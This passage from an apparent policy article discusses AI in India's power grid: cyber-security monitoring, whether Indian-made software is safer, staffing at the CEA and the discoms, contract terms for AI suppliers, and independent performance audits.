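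AI can also help defend the grid against cyber attacks. Grid India has a security centre that monitors its office and control systems day and night, according to Power Line's *AI in Grid Operations* (2025). Some of its tools learn how users and networks normally behave and flag anything unusual, such as an engineer's account copying files at 3 am. Others can respond automatically, and these need the same care as automatic switching because an operator who logs in from an unusual place during a storm may look like an intruder.

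### Would Indian-made software be safer?

Pankaj Agarwal, the power secretary, told the conclave that AI and cyber security must advance together and that applications developed in India would give the country more control over their code, Financial Express reported. He has a point, because a foreign government can order its companies to stop supplying updates, and an Indian utility could more easily enforce a contract in an Indian court.

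Rooftop solar is the strongest example. More than 80 per cent of India's installed rooftop inverters reportedly come from Chinese companies, and their data often reaches manufacturers abroad, according to India Smart Grid Forum figures published in Construction World. The United States has similar worries, and in August 2026 an order declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment for its high-voltage grid. The order also covers software and suppliers' remote access, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026*.

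What a buyer may do with a program matters more than where it was written. An electricity distribution company that holds the source code of a foreign program can inspect, repair and retrain it if it has the staff, but it can't do any of this with a program rented from a Bengaluru firm without its source code. Indian developers also build on imported chips and on open-source software from around the world, and their code can have security holes too.

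India could use a government portal for trusted suppliers to vet individual products without excluding foreign ones. Rediff's *Cybersecurity for Power Systems* reports that the power ministry has ordered that, from January 2026, IT equipment and services it identifies must go through such a portal.

Agarwal's argument is convincing for software that can operate equipment, where a hidden fault could do immediate damage and replacing the supplier might take years. It is weaker for forecasts, because a utility can check a foreign solar forecast against actual output every day and keep a second provider ready. Excluding foreign forecasters would rule out Open Climate Fix, which is British.

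### Staff, contracts and audits

The CEA has 54 officers working on AI, and Prasad says they receive regular training in its tools and practical uses, Business Standard reported. That seems enough to write guidelines and test a few important tools, but it is far too few to supervise every discom's purchases, and the officers don't work in the discoms' control rooms. A discom needs at least one engineer who knows its network and one analyst who can test a model without the vendor's help, and it has to keep both. Discom officials have blamed frequent transfers for their slow use of meter data, so it would be worth giving these posts a minimum term, like the security officer's three years.

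Field staff need training too. Bhatiani and Chowdhary imagine a lineman called out at 2 am whose software has already worked out what probably failed, which parts he needs and what the safety risks are. That could save him a trip, but the software could be wrong, so he still has to test the line and earth it before he touches it.

A utility has the most power over a supplier before signing the contract. From April 2027, the regulations will also place some duties directly on suppliers. According to Legal 500, suppliers must provide recovery procedures, have a process for reporting weaknesses, and supply security updates for the length of the contract or the system's useful life, whichever is longer. KPMG notes that cyber security checks will also become part of acceptance tests at the factory and on site. The regulations are about security, so the utility has to put performance requirements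 in the contract.

| Contract term | Reason |
|---|---|
| Payment depends on beating the present method in a live trial | The supplier bears part of the risk that the tool doesn't work |
| The utility owns its data and every stored prediction | It can check the results and change supplier |
| The supplier announces each new version and repeats the tests | An update can make a good tool worse |
| The utility can obtain the code and model if the supplier closes | Many AI suppliers are young companies |
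| The supplier helps with inquiries after an accident | Investigators need the logs and someone who can explain them |

An annual cyber audit doesn't test whether a tool is useful, so a discom could pass with a secure forecasting tool that is wrong every evening. Checking performance requires a different auditor who neither sold nor chose the tool and who can see its original predictions. A university or a neighbouring state's despatch centre could check a forecast this way in a few weeks.

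India's national auditor, the CAG, could review the larger projects. CAG (2026) announced that it had started a performance audit of discoms and planned others on battery storage, transmission and the Green Energy Corridor. The list does not include AI systems, but K Subramaniam, a director general at the auditor, has called for rigorous checks of connected devices, software and supply chains, according to Tech Observer. The discom audit would be a sensible place to start, since auditors could ask each discom which AI tools it has paid for and whether anyone kept a record of the tools' predictions.
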